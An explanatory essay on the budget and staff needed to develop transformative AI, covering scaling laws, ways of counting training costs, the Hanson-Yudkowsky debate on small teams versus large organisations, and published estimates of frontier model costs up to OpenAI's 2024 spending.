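# The budget and staff needed to develop transformative AI

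## What counts as the budget and staff of an AI project

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. People who expect it disagree about whether ten people with a few million dollars and the right idea could build it, or whether it would take thousands of people and hundreds of billions of dollars. Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has signed contracts for computing capacity on the scale of the larger sum. The smaller sum is harder to dismiss than it looks, partly because "budget", "staff" and "small" each have several meanings, and two people who give opposite answers may not be talking about the same thing.

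### Transformative AI and AGI

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Holden Karnofsky roughly defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a more detailed definition, which a technology can meet in any of three ways. AI systems could do all the work of human scientists in developing another technology that then drives such a change. They could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. Or a technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could become the main driver of such a change.

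Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that does most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, and Karnofsky quoted a stricter one from Wikipedia, a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. He meant "transformative AI" to be the looser term. A system that greatly sped up science but was useless at most other things could be transformative without being AGI. It might also be cheaper to build, though nobody has shown that.

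Not everyone finds the definition usable. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would amount to. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, concedes that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) says the debate continues, and its paraphrase of Karnofsky adds that the change would happen much faster than the earlier revolutions.

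Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than by a technical specification. No one knows which abilities would be enough to transform an economy, so no one can estimate their cost directly. The test about jobs and wages also depends on running costs, because a system that could do half the world's paid work but cost far more than the workers would fail it. The budget question therefore covers the cost of running a model as well as the cost of making it.

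### How developers make a model

Ordinary software follows instructions that programmers wrote. Today's leading AI models use deep learning, in which programmers write a training procedure that sets the model's weights. These numbers, which most papers call parameters, determine the strength of the connections in a large network. When the model makes mistakes on its training examples, the procedure adjusts the weights so that the model does better.

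The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work into stages. Staff and contractors first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, the developer then runs a huge quantity of text, images or audio through the network for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model is trained at this stage to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but is unrefined. In post-training, the developer refines it by training it on selected examples and by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Post-training takes less computing than pre-training but much more human labour.

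In AI, "compute" can mean either calculations or the chips that do them. People measure and compare training runs by their total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. The final training run is the one that produces the released model. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at the time of its release, or one of those trained with the most compute. A frontier developer is a company or project that builds such models.

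Developers do a good deal of work before the final training run. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that a developer can typically afford to train its largest model only once, so it has to choose the settings beforehand by training many smaller models and extrapolating from them. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 for their paper. Denain and Wu (2026) add in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that developers also test new ideas, generate synthetic data (training material produced by AI systems), and train whole models that they never release.

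AI systems continue to use compute after release, since they need it to answer users, a process called inference. Reasoning systems use more compute per answer because they work through intermediate steps first.

### Why more compute has bought more capability

Developers spend so much on chips because of a regularity called a scaling law. It concerns a model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text that it has not seen. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form:

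$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here *L* is the loss of a model trained with compute *C*, *L*∞ is a floor that the loss stays above however much compute is used, *A* is a constant, and α sets how fast the loss falls towards the floor. Multiplying compute by a given factor removes a fixed fraction of the loss above the floor.

The fraction is small. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) fitted a version without the floor and found an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, and halving the loss would take roughly a million times the compute. Although these returns are poor, Kaplan and colleagues found that the pattern held over many orders of magnitude. A developer can therefore train small models, extrapolate from the results and have a fair idea of what a much larger run will achieve before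 paying for it.

A model's capability depends on how its training compute is used as well as on the amount. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a developer with a fixed compute budget must choose between a larger model and more data. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this tradeoff with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Chinchilla beat the earlier Gopher on a wide range of tests, although Gopher had used the same compute on a model four times as large with about a quarter of the data. Algorithmic efficiency measures the gains from better methods of any kind, as the factor by which they cut the compute needed for the same capability. These gains are part of the reason the price of a given capability falls over time.

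The formulas are fairly reliable as summaries of what people have measured. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that one of the three fits in the Chinchilla paper was wrong and had implausibly narrow error bars, but the corrected fit agreed with the other two. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) criticizes the two-variable formula behind that fit more strongly, because it often matches the data worse than other methods do and lacks theoretical support.

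The larger gap is between loss and usefulness. Models with lower loss have tended to perform better on many tasks, but particular skills can appear abruptly, and no scaling law predicts economic transformation. Progress also doesn't always come from a larger training run. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of its GPT models, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such trends, counts GPT-5 as an exception. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. A budget that covers only one large pre-training run omits the cost of both.

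### Five quantities that pass for "the cost"

News reports and arguments about what AI costs draw on at least five different figures.

| Quantity | What it covers | Where it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised cost of the final training run | The part of the hardware's price that the run uses up as the hardware loses value, usually with energy added | Comparing one model with another |
| Development compute | All compute for research and development: experiments, failed runs, synthetic data and final training runs | Judging what it takes to work out how to build a model |
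| Acquisition cost | The price of buying the chips and servers outright | Judging how much capital a newcomer needs |
| Staff pay | Salaries, benefits and company shares for researchers, engineers and managers | Judging what the expertise costs |
| Total company spending | Research and development, service to customers, sales and the rest | Judging how much money a developer must find each year |

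The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some costs twice. The amortised cost is part of the acquisition cost, and the final training run is part of development compute.

The estimated cost of training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, depends heavily on whether the full price of the hardware is counted. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the amortised cost of the final training run, including energy, at 40 million dollars, and the price of the hardware used for it at 800 million. Of that hardware price, the amortised cost includes only the value the chips lost during the run, since the owner could use them for something else afterwards.

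Someone who wants to show that AI is within reach of a modest organisation can quote the first number, and someone who wants to show the opposite can quote the second. Cottier and colleagues recommend the amortised figure for the economics of training and using models over a long period, and the acquisition figure for the barrier that a new entrant faces. That seems right, with one complication. A newcomer can rent. A team that found a cloud company willing to lease it the cluster for a few months would pay something nearer the lower figure, while a team that had to own the machines would need the higher one before it trained anything. (It would need more than that, in fact, because the 800 million leaves out the data centre around the servers.)

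When an AI developer rents computing capacity, the cost of buying the hardware and buildings appears in the owner's accounts as capital spending, a company's yearly outlay on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Epoch AI notes that its figures for OpenAI's 2024 compute are cloud expenses, not the price of the data centres, which Microsoft owned. The capital spending reported in headlines about the largest technology companies therefore buys capacity for many models and customers over several years.

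Outsiders know least about development compute. Denain and Wu found that final training runs accounted for a minority of R&D compute spending at OpenAI and at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Cottier and colleagues had assumed a larger share for the final run. The two measures differ slightly, because Cottier and colleagues count the work towards one model, whereas Denain and Wu count everything a company's researchers did over about a year, some of which may serve later models or none. Denain and Wu also caution that the final run's share of spending differs from its share of FLOP, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during the final run.

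Estimates of staff pay depend on who counts as staff and whether shares count as pay. Cottier and colleagues include researchers, engineers and managers but leave out operations and data-centre workers. Their results with and without shares differ greatly. Because many of the contributors listed on a model's paper gave the project only part of their week, they also convert the list into full-time equivalents, each equal to one person working full time.

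Total spending is the broadest figure and the easiest to misread, because it includes more than the cost of development. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's share prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), lists three main costs: running Claude for paying customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. The first and third grow with the number of customers, who pay for them, so they are not development costs. But the cost of serving customers is hard to separate from the cost of development, because Anthropic runs its compute as one pool and does not disclose how it decides the split. Developers also trade one cost against the other. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they often train a small model on far more data than the scaling law recommends, which wastes compute in training but makes the model cheap to use afterwards.

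### Little code, few people, little money

A project can be small in three ways, and being small in one does not make it small in the others.

A transformative AI system can have little code, especially if it uses deep learning, because the training procedure does work that programmers would otherwise do by hand. Kaplan and colleagues found that at a fixed number of parameters, the network's proportions, such as its depth relative to its width, made very little difference to the loss. The decisive program could well fit on a few pages, but its short length would not reduce the electricity bill for running it.

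Ten researchers with a rich backer could in principle rent a very large cluster. The project could employ only those ten people because other companies' employees would have designed the chips, run the data centre and labelled the data. The rental price would include much of that labour. The project's staff count therefore depends on whether one includes those companies' employees.

Or the team can have little money. This is the strongest of the three claims, and the scaling law is evidence against it, at least for present methods. A team with little money has to find a method far more efficient than current ones, or benefit from compute that someone else paid for.

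### Being first and coming later

A team that arrives second can more easily benefit from someone else's compute. It can use distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Because distillation requires a stronger model, it cannot directly advance the frontier, but it can help others catch up.

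Followers also have cheaper kinds of help. Denain and Wu mention publications, rumours, studying a rival's model from the outside, and simply knowing that something is possible, which helps a team decide where to aim. If this help saves a follower many experiments, its final training runs should take up a larger share of its research compute than a leader's do. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai's share looks much like OpenAI's. Denain and Wu regard three companies with wide error bars as inconclusive, so the size of the follower's saving remains uncertain, though there are good reasons to expect one.

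The first developer to reach a capability pays for wrong turns, at least some of which later developers can skip. When a small team reproduces last year's frontier model on a small budget, that budget shows only what it costs to reproduce an existing capability. As long as there is no transformative system to copy, building one could cost much more.

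## Arguments for a small team and for a large organisation

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) gave artificial intelligence its name in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which asked the Rockefeller Foundation for 13,500 dollars to bring ten men together at Dartmouth College for two months. They thought a group of that size could make real progress in that time. Programmers, economists and philosophers have argued ever since about how small a successful project could be. Most don't say whether "small" means little code, few people or little money, although several of their arguments hold for one of these and fail for another.

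### The case for a small team

John McCarthy and his three co-authors started from the conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They granted that the computers of 1955 might be too slow, and have too little memory, to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the major obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that took full advantage of them. If so, the scarce input is ideas, which a carefully selected group of scientists can supply.

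Their budget fits this reasoning. It covers six academic salaries of 1,200 dollars each, two graduate students at 700 dollars each, travel, rent, a secretary and a contingency reserve. (These items add up to 13,000 dollars, 500 short of the stated total of 13,500.) It includes no money for computer time. It also leaves out the pay of participants from IBM and Bell Telephone Laboratories, because McCarthy and colleagues expected their employers to support them, so the project was a little larger than its budget. According to Philanthropy Roundtable, an American association of donors, the foundation awarded 7,500 dollars.

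In the Dartmouth proposal, four men hoped to make a significant advance on one or more problems in AI over one summer. People sometimes unfairly remember it as a promise to solve AI in that time. One of the four, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, wrote that he did not know how many years or generations his own line of research would take.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who studies the risks of advanced AI, made a more ambitious argument in 2008, in an online debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected the posts; "foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself very quickly. Yudkowsky's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

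1. A simple process can produce things far more complicated than itself. Natural selection is much simpler than a cat.
2. Rare changes to the process matter more than additions to its products. Sexual reproduction changed the pace of evolution, and writing and science changed the pace of history.
3. Nothing so far has been able to redesign the main process. Scientists have improved their methods, but they think with the same kind of brain as the first farmers.
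4. An AI that understood its own design well enough to rewrite it would escape that limit, and each improvement could help it to make the next.

If all this is right, an AI's builders have to supply only the process, not everything the AI will later learn or invent. In a live debate with Hanson in 2011, Yudkowsky described a project in which a programming team adds some deep new insights to what other scientists have published, goes into its basement, and builds an AI that can reprogram itself.

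The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Brian Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, an essay written largely in 2014, doubts that an AI's understanding of its own code would make so much difference. He argues that human programmers already understood the code of the AI systems they worked on, and that improving those far less intelligent systems ought to have been easier than improving an equal. Yudkowsky's evidence for the other side is analogy. He observed that natural selection had not needed exponentially more time for each step from earlier hominids to humans, but acknowledged that such analogies support qualitative predictions at best.

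John Carmack, the programmer known for the video game *Doom*, made a narrower claim that is easier to check. In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, an interview from February 2023, he said that one person could write the source code for AGI, and that it would come to a few tens of thousands of lines, compared with 20 to 30 million for the Chrome browser. A person's DNA holds less than a gigabyte of information, and he put the brain's part of it at about 40 megabytes. He argued that since this is enough to specify a brain, a short program should be enough to specify an intelligent system. He also noted that the core code of a model such as GPT-3 runs to thousands of lines, excluding the general-purpose software underneath it. He estimated that about half a dozen insights were still missing.

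The DNA argument shows at most that a short program exists, not that anyone can find it cheaply. Evolution took billions of years to arrive at the genome. A genome also doesn't contain what an educated adult knows. As Tomasik remarks, a person isolated from society probably couldn't work out general relativity in a lifetime, because human achievements depend on a culture that took thousands of years to build.

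Carmack would probably accept much of this. The claim that one person could write AGI is about the amount of code, and he described AGI as a simple program "exploited at massive scale". He said a team of researchers was still most likely to develop it. Investors put 20 million dollars into his company, Keen Technologies, but he told them only that he had a non-negligible chance of working out some of the important things.

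### The case for a large organisation

Hanson opened his side of the main debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to spend millions on tools that help it make better tools, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge when it can dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew was the team of Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer who demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart saw earlier than almost anyone how computers could help people improve computers, and he led a skilled team for years. But the team's tools did not make it radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it dispersed after he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate in a large community of builders and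 users.

His general argument goes like this:

1. Intelligence is ability averaged over many mental tasks.
2. Different tasks need different pieces of knowledge and skill. Getting these details right matters more than the architecture, which is the overall design of the system.
3. A large community gathers the pieces over a long time, and a small project can't gather them by itself.
4. So a small project can't get far ahead of everyone else in general ability.

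Hanson supported the second premise with his own experience. Tomasik quotes him as saying that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. Hanson made much the same point in a later conversation published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, where he stressed the ability to do many small things robustly in complicated environments. He has also doubted that even a project as large as the one that produced nuclear weapons could innovate enough to overtake the world.

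Hanson and Yudkowsky came close to agreeing on the source of their disagreement. Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. The lead grows when design is "lumpy", meaning that quality depends more on a few crucial choices than on many small ones. It shrinks when information leaks, because rivals can copy the leader. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added a few conditions, including how quickly a competitor can use its output in its next round of work. He thought this helped to explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not.

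Hanson's conclusion is about relative position. Even if he is right that no small project will get far ahead of the rest of the world, a small team could still build the first AGI a few months before ten other teams do. His third premise bears more directly on the budget, because if general ability consists of thousands of separately made pieces, somebody has to pay for them.

In a passage that Tomasik quotes, Anders Sandberg, a futurist then at Oxford, argued that the growth of knowledge sets a lower limit on the size of a project that draws on many fields. The more there is to know, the less of it any one person can master, so people specialise. Such a project therefore needs specialists in many fields, and a small group that hires the ones it lacks will no longer be small.

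That limit depends on how many fields the work draws on, and the number of fields can fall as well as rise. Carmack came to AI from games and rockets. He asked Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, for a reading list, and received about 40 papers that Sutskever said covered 90 per cent of what mattered. One person can study that many. The papers would not have taught him to design a chip or run a data centre, but a small team can buy those things.

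Tomasik uses Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, as a rough measure of the effort involved. It took 15 people about four years (he puts a question mark after the four), or about 60 person-years, and they had tools that millions of others had developed. An AI with a decisive advantage over the rest of the world would be a much larger leap than Watson. Tomasik considers how many more people it would take a main point of contention between those who expect a sudden takeoff and those who expect a gradual one. He leans towards a large number, arguing that individual advances in AI have never brought astronomical improvements. He cites the software engineer Fred Brooks, who doubted that any single development would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade.

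Counting person-years in this way assumes that the method stays the same while the task grows. IBM's engineers built Watson from many separate components for analysing questions and scoring answers, whereas later language models answer quiz questions as a by-product of their general training. Watson's 60 person-years are therefore a poor guide to the labour that newer methods need, since the field has largely abandoned Watson's approach.

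Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods which exploit computing power beat methods built on human knowledge in the long run, and by a wide margin. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers began by building systems around what human experts knew. This helped for a while, but progress levelled off. General methods based on search and learning then overtook these systems because they kept improving as computing power grew and became cheaper.

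Sutton's essay counts equally against Hanson's picture of intelligence as a great many separately crafted pieces, which favours a large organisation, and the hope that a clever idea can replace computation, which favours a small team. As an argument for large organisations it is incomplete, because Sutton relied on computing becoming cheaper for everyone, and a small team willing to wait benefits too. The scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published a year later completes the argument. A developer who can predict how much ten times the compute will improve a model has a reason to buy it now, and a team that can't afford it falls behind while it waits.

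### Bostrom on the size of the successful project

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom left open whether a small team or a large organisation would develop machine intelligence. He thought some routes clearly needed a large project. Copying a whole human brain into software, for example, would take expensive equipment and many kinds of expertise. For AI in the ordinary sense, he did not rule out a very large research programme, a small group or even a lone hacker.

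Bostrom thought the size of the project needed depended on the system's design. A large project would be needed for a system with many parts that people must adjust to one another and then fill with hand-coded knowledge. A small team or even an individual might succeed if the system depends on getting a few basic principles right. That is more likely if earlier researchers have published most of their work, since the small team then has to make only the last breakthrough. This resembles Hanson's point about lumpy design, but Bostrom also separated the cost of the final step from the cost of the earlier work.

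He had another reason for taking small projects seriously. The outside world may have far more research capability than any one project, but most of it isn't focused on the project's own system, so a smaller and more concentrated effort could pull ahead. Tomasik quotes this argument, and the Watson comparison was a reply to it.

Deep learning fits neither of Bostrom's two designs very well. Its code depends on a few principles, as in his small-team case, but a useful model also contains an enormous amount of knowledge, which developers add through compute rather than manual work.

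### How the arguments have fared

The small-team side was right about the length of the code. The Transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's large language models, is the best test of the rest of its argument. Ashish Vaswani, Noam Shazeer and six colleagues introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), from work they did at Google. They trained their models on a single machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs, the kind of chip that does most AI training), and their larger model took three and a half days. They estimated that this run used about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Chinchilla, a Transformer that followed five years later, used roughly 26,000 times as much.

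Eight people with one machine thus developed the most important design of the period, but they were not building AGI. They tested the Transformer mainly on translation, where it beat the best earlier systems by a useful but unspectacular margin. Tomasik had guessed that the most groundbreaking advances in machine learning might cut error rates by about half, and the original results were consistent with that guess. The design's full value became clear only when other people made it thousands of times larger. The eight also built on several years of published research and worked for a company that already had the chips.

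Sutskever drew on this history in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. In 2012 he had helped to build AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom, and its three authors used two GPUs. He said that no experiment for the Transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs. He concluded that research needs some compute, but that it is far from obvious that it needs the largest amount ever. Sutskever had an interest in this being true, because he had left OpenAI and was running a company with much less compute than the leaders, though it had raised about three billion dollars. He conceded that anyone who wants to build the very best system gains from much more compute, especially while everyone is using the same method.

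The core methods came from groups of three and eight people, while the companies that turn those methods into frontier models employ thousands. Sandberg's minimum therefore seems to apply to building the finished models and hardly at all to inventing the methods.

The hope of developing transformative AI with little money has proved the least realistic. McCarthy and colleagues were wrong to treat programs as so much more important than machines. Their 1955 list of topics already included networks of artificial neurons, and Rochester had been simulating these on IBM's computers without finding a way to solve problems that required originality. He blamed gaps in the understanding of the brain. Carmack suggested another explanation when he told Dallas Innovates that a lot of neglected work from the 1970s to the 1990s didn't work because researchers were trying it on one-megahertz computers instead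 of clusters of GPUs.

The most capable AI systems have come from companies with large computing clusters, rather than from a small team in a basement, as Yudkowsky envisaged. They were developed in many steps that outsiders could watch. Insights have also spread between companies. Carmack observed in 2023 that each of the big companies could reproduce the others' work within a couple of months, because they all drew on the same pool of academic researchers. Hanson correctly anticipated leaks of this kind.

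Hanson did less well on where the content would come from. In his debate post "I Heart Cyc", he found plausible Douglas Lenat's view that an AI project mostly needs content and that its architecture plays a supporting role. Lenat's team had been entering common-sense facts by hand into a database called Cyc since the 1980s. Language models later picked up a good deal of common sense, along with translation, programming and many other skills, from one training procedure applied to general text, without a separate module for each skill. The choice between learning and hand-coding made a very large difference.

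### What each side can still reply

Hanson could fairly reply that the content did come from a large community, since billions of people wrote the text and developers merely copied it. This fits Tomasik's remark that in his experience algorithms matter less than the data they learn from. On this reading, Hanson was right about the source of ability but wrong about how a project would acquire it. Copying text takes few people, but training on it takes a great deal of compute, so a small team's main difficulty is money. Hanson could add that he had said good software ideas usually have to wait until hardware is cheap enough, which is close to Sutton's lesson.

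Yudkowsky replies that he was writing about an AI able to redesign itself at every level, and nobody has built one. What companies have achieved with less capable systems can neither refute nor support him, but it makes his starting point less likely. If present methods produce such an AI, its first version will probably run in a large company's data centre, after its builders have already spent the money.

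The remaining possibility is a method far more efficient than present ones. Carmack has argued that a year of life amounts to about a billion frames of video, and that a one-year-old is plainly intelligent without having seen all the data on the internet. A correct algorithm should therefore need much less data than current models do. The gap is large enough that today's methods may be far from the limit of efficiency, even though evolution had already shaped the infant's brain. Carmack's own search for such a method is at an early stage. Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) describes an experiment in which a robot plays a real Atari console through a camera and a mechanical joystick, to test learning methods on difficulties that simulations leave out.

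Even if a small team found such a method, it might not stay ahead. Large companies would learn of it, probably soon, and run it on far more chips. Methods have spread this way before: Google's researchers published the Transformer, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. To develop transformative AI first, a small team would have to keep its method secret for long enough, or the method would have to be efficient enough to work with the compute the team could already afford. Keen's 20 million dollars is half the estimated amortised cost of GPT-4's final training run, so a method twice as efficient would have let Keen pay for that run, but not for any experiments or salaries. GPT-4 did not transform the economy, and nobody knows how much more efficient a method would have to be for Keen to build a system that did.

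## What a frontier model costs to develop

The figure of $40 million for GPT-4's final training run is an outside estimate by Cottier and colleagues, based on a method they published in 2024 and revised in 2025. They start with the price of the chips, account for depreciation, and add the cost of electricity. For four models, they also included the cost of experiments and staff, though later evidence suggests that they underestimated the cost of experiments.

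### Pricing the final training run

The first input is the price of one chip plus its share of the server and network. Where Cottier and colleagues knew only the price of a bare GPU, they usually multiplied it by 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, then by 1.23 to cover the equipment that joins servers into a cluster. A 15,000-dollar chip therefore costs about 30,000 dollars installed. Google rented out its own AI chips, called TPUs, but did not sell them, so they had no purchase price. Cottier and colleagues instead used a middle value between the likely manufacturing cost and the price of a comparable GPU, which came to about 5,000 dollars per chip before the server and network.

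Cottier and colleagues assume that chips lose value because newer ones do the same work more cheaply. They take over an earlier finding that the performance of AI chips per dollar improved by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. At that rate a chip keeps about 72 per cent of its value after a year. Let *P* be the price of an installed chip, *r* the rate of 0.14, and *t* the years between the date when buyers could first get the chip and the start of training. The chip's value *V* when training starts is then:

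$$V = P \times 10^{-rt}$$

The cost of the run is the value that the chips lose while it lasts. Outsiders often don't know how many chips a developer used or for how long, but they can estimate the product of the two, called chip-hours, by dividing the run's total FLOP by the speed at which each chip worked. With *H* for chip-hours, and 8,760 hours in a year, the formula is:

$$\text{Amortised cost} \approx V \times \frac{H}{8760} \times r \ln 10$$

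The last factor, *r* ln 10, is about 0.32. It is the fraction of its initial value that a chip would lose in a year if it kept losing value as fast as it does at the start.

Here is an invented example. A developer buys 10,000 newly released chips at 30,000 dollars each, installed, and trains a model on them for 100 days from the day of purchase. The hardware costs 300 million dollars. The run takes 24 million chip-hours, or about 2,740 chip-years, and 30,000 × 2,740 × 0.322 comes to about 26.5 million dollars. (Exact exponential depreciation gives 25.4 million. The formula is a straight-line approximation, and the difference is small beside the other uncertainties.)

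If the developer had started the same run a year later on the same chips, the run would have cost about 19 million, because the chips would already have lost over a quarter of their value. Under the formula, that earlier loss counts toward the cost of whatever the chips were used for in the meantime. If they sat idle, the loss isn't counted in any model's cost, so a company with idle chips spends more than the total amortised cost of its runs.

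Electricity costs much less. Cottier and colleagues multiply the chip-hours by the combined maximum power draw of a chip and its share of the server, then by the average fraction of that maximum the hardware uses. They estimate this fraction at 75 per cent for GPUs. They add 10 per cent for cooling and power distribution at the largest cloud companies, or 25 per cent elsewhere, and multiply by the industrial price of electricity. If the invented cluster draws at most 1.4 kilowatts per chip, belongs to one of the largest cloud companies and runs on electricity priced at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for the run costs about 2.2 million dollars.

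Renting the chips would cost more. Epoch AI puts the general rental price of an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, at about two dollars an hour. At that price, 24 million chip-hours cost 48 million dollars. Cottier and colleagues found that, for real models, costs based on public rental prices were on average about twice as high as amortised costs. They prefer the amortised figure for large developers, most of which own their chips or negotiate private terms.

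The estimates for individual models are rough. For a run on GPUs, Cottier and colleagues put the 90 per cent range at 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate. For GPT-4, with a central estimate of $40 million, that is $12 million to $160 million. The estimates exclude interest on loans, the data centre around the cluster and the cost of acquiring data.

The method can be checked on two models, because there is separate evidence of the computing they used and what it cost. For OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3, the training log implies a cost of 1.98 million dollars. The amortised method gave 0.7 million and the rental method 1.5 million. For BLOOM, an open model built with a public grant, the final run's share of the grant comes to about 1.2 million, which lies between the two estimates. The amortised figure was too low for both models. Two small models don't prove much, but they suggest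 that the 40 million figure is more likely too low than too high.

### Growth from 2016 to 2023

Cottier and colleagues applied the method to 41 models that each ranked in the top ten for training compute when released. From 2016 onwards, the amortised cost of such models grew by a factor of 2.4 a year (90 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). At that rate, the cost doubles about every nine months and grows about 460-fold in seven years.

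The growth rate is more reliable than the cost estimate for any single model. Cottier and colleagues found that costs grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, whether they used rental prices or the price of buying the hardware. Assuming faster or slower depreciation made no significant difference, because it moved the early and late estimates together. Leaving out the models trained on Google's chips, whose prices are the least certain, had a larger effect and raised growth to a factor of about three a year.

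On average, AI chips accounted for 44 per cent of the cost of a training run, the rest of the servers for 29 per cent, the network for 17 per cent and energy for 9 per cent. Although energy is a small share of the cost, a company can wait years for a large enough connection to the grid.

Cottier and colleagues estimated costs beyond the final training run for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. To account for experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning, they multiplied the final run's compute by a factor between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2. They calculated staff costs by multiplying the number of full-time equivalents by typical pay, which they put at about 330,000 dollars a year, including shares and benefits. For every model except Gemini Ultra, they assumed that the median contributor spent one-fifth of a full working week on it.

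On these assumptions, staff made up 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of development, hardware 47 to 64 per cent, and energy 2 to 6 per cent. These figures count equity as part of staff pay. Without equity, the staff share was 19 to 33 per cent. The staff share changed little from GPT-3 to GPT-4, while the amortised cost of hardware for the whole of development rose from $4 million to $90 million, so staff costs must have grown roughly as fast as hardware costs, at least between those two models.

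Cottier and colleagues think the 49 per cent share for Gemini Ultra is unusually high. Google gets its own chips cheaply, which lowers the hardware bill, and the Gemini paper lists so many contributors that even a very low estimate of the time each one spent may overstate the total. They warn against applying any of these shares to later models.

### The billion-dollar training run

Cottier and colleagues also projected from their trend that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. A cost of $40 million in March 2023, growing 2.4 times a year, passes $1 billion late in 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected this sooner, saying in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year.

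GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, allows a partial test of the trend. Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona and other evidence to estimate that training took 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of 1.50 to 3 dollars per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric means of these ranges gives about 390 million dollars. The trend predicts an amortised cost of about 220 million for that date, or about 440 million at rental prices if renting costs twice as much, as it usually does. GPT-4.5 therefore fits the trend well, and it probably cost less than half of what Amodei had expected someone to spend in 2024.

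The fit is weaker evidence than it seems because the ranges are so wide. The result could be anywhere from $130 million, using all the low values, to $1.2 billion, using all the high ones. The fit is also to only one model, which falls roughly halfway between GPT-4 and the date of the projection.

The evidence for 2026 is indirect. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about 50 billion dollars on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. A billion-dollar run would take 2 per cent of that, a smaller share than GPT-4.5 appears to have taken of OpenAI's compute in 2024. OpenAI can therefore easily afford such a run. This is some reason to expect the projection to come true on time, but it doesn't show that any particular model cost that much.

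### From the final run to all research

OpenAI's 2024 figures also show that only a small part of its research budget went on the runs that produced its models. The figures are based on documents that investors saw in September 2024 and that *The Information* and *The New York Times* reported on. According to Epoch AI, the documents showed OpenAI spending $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference that year. They also listed $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which would mean that OpenAI incurred $2 billion of research compute costs in 2024. Because nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, Epoch AI added the two to get $5 billion of development compute.

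Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced from about spring 2024 to spring 2025, allowing for the delay between training a model and releasing it. The estimate was about $500 million, a tenth of the total. GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the $500 million.

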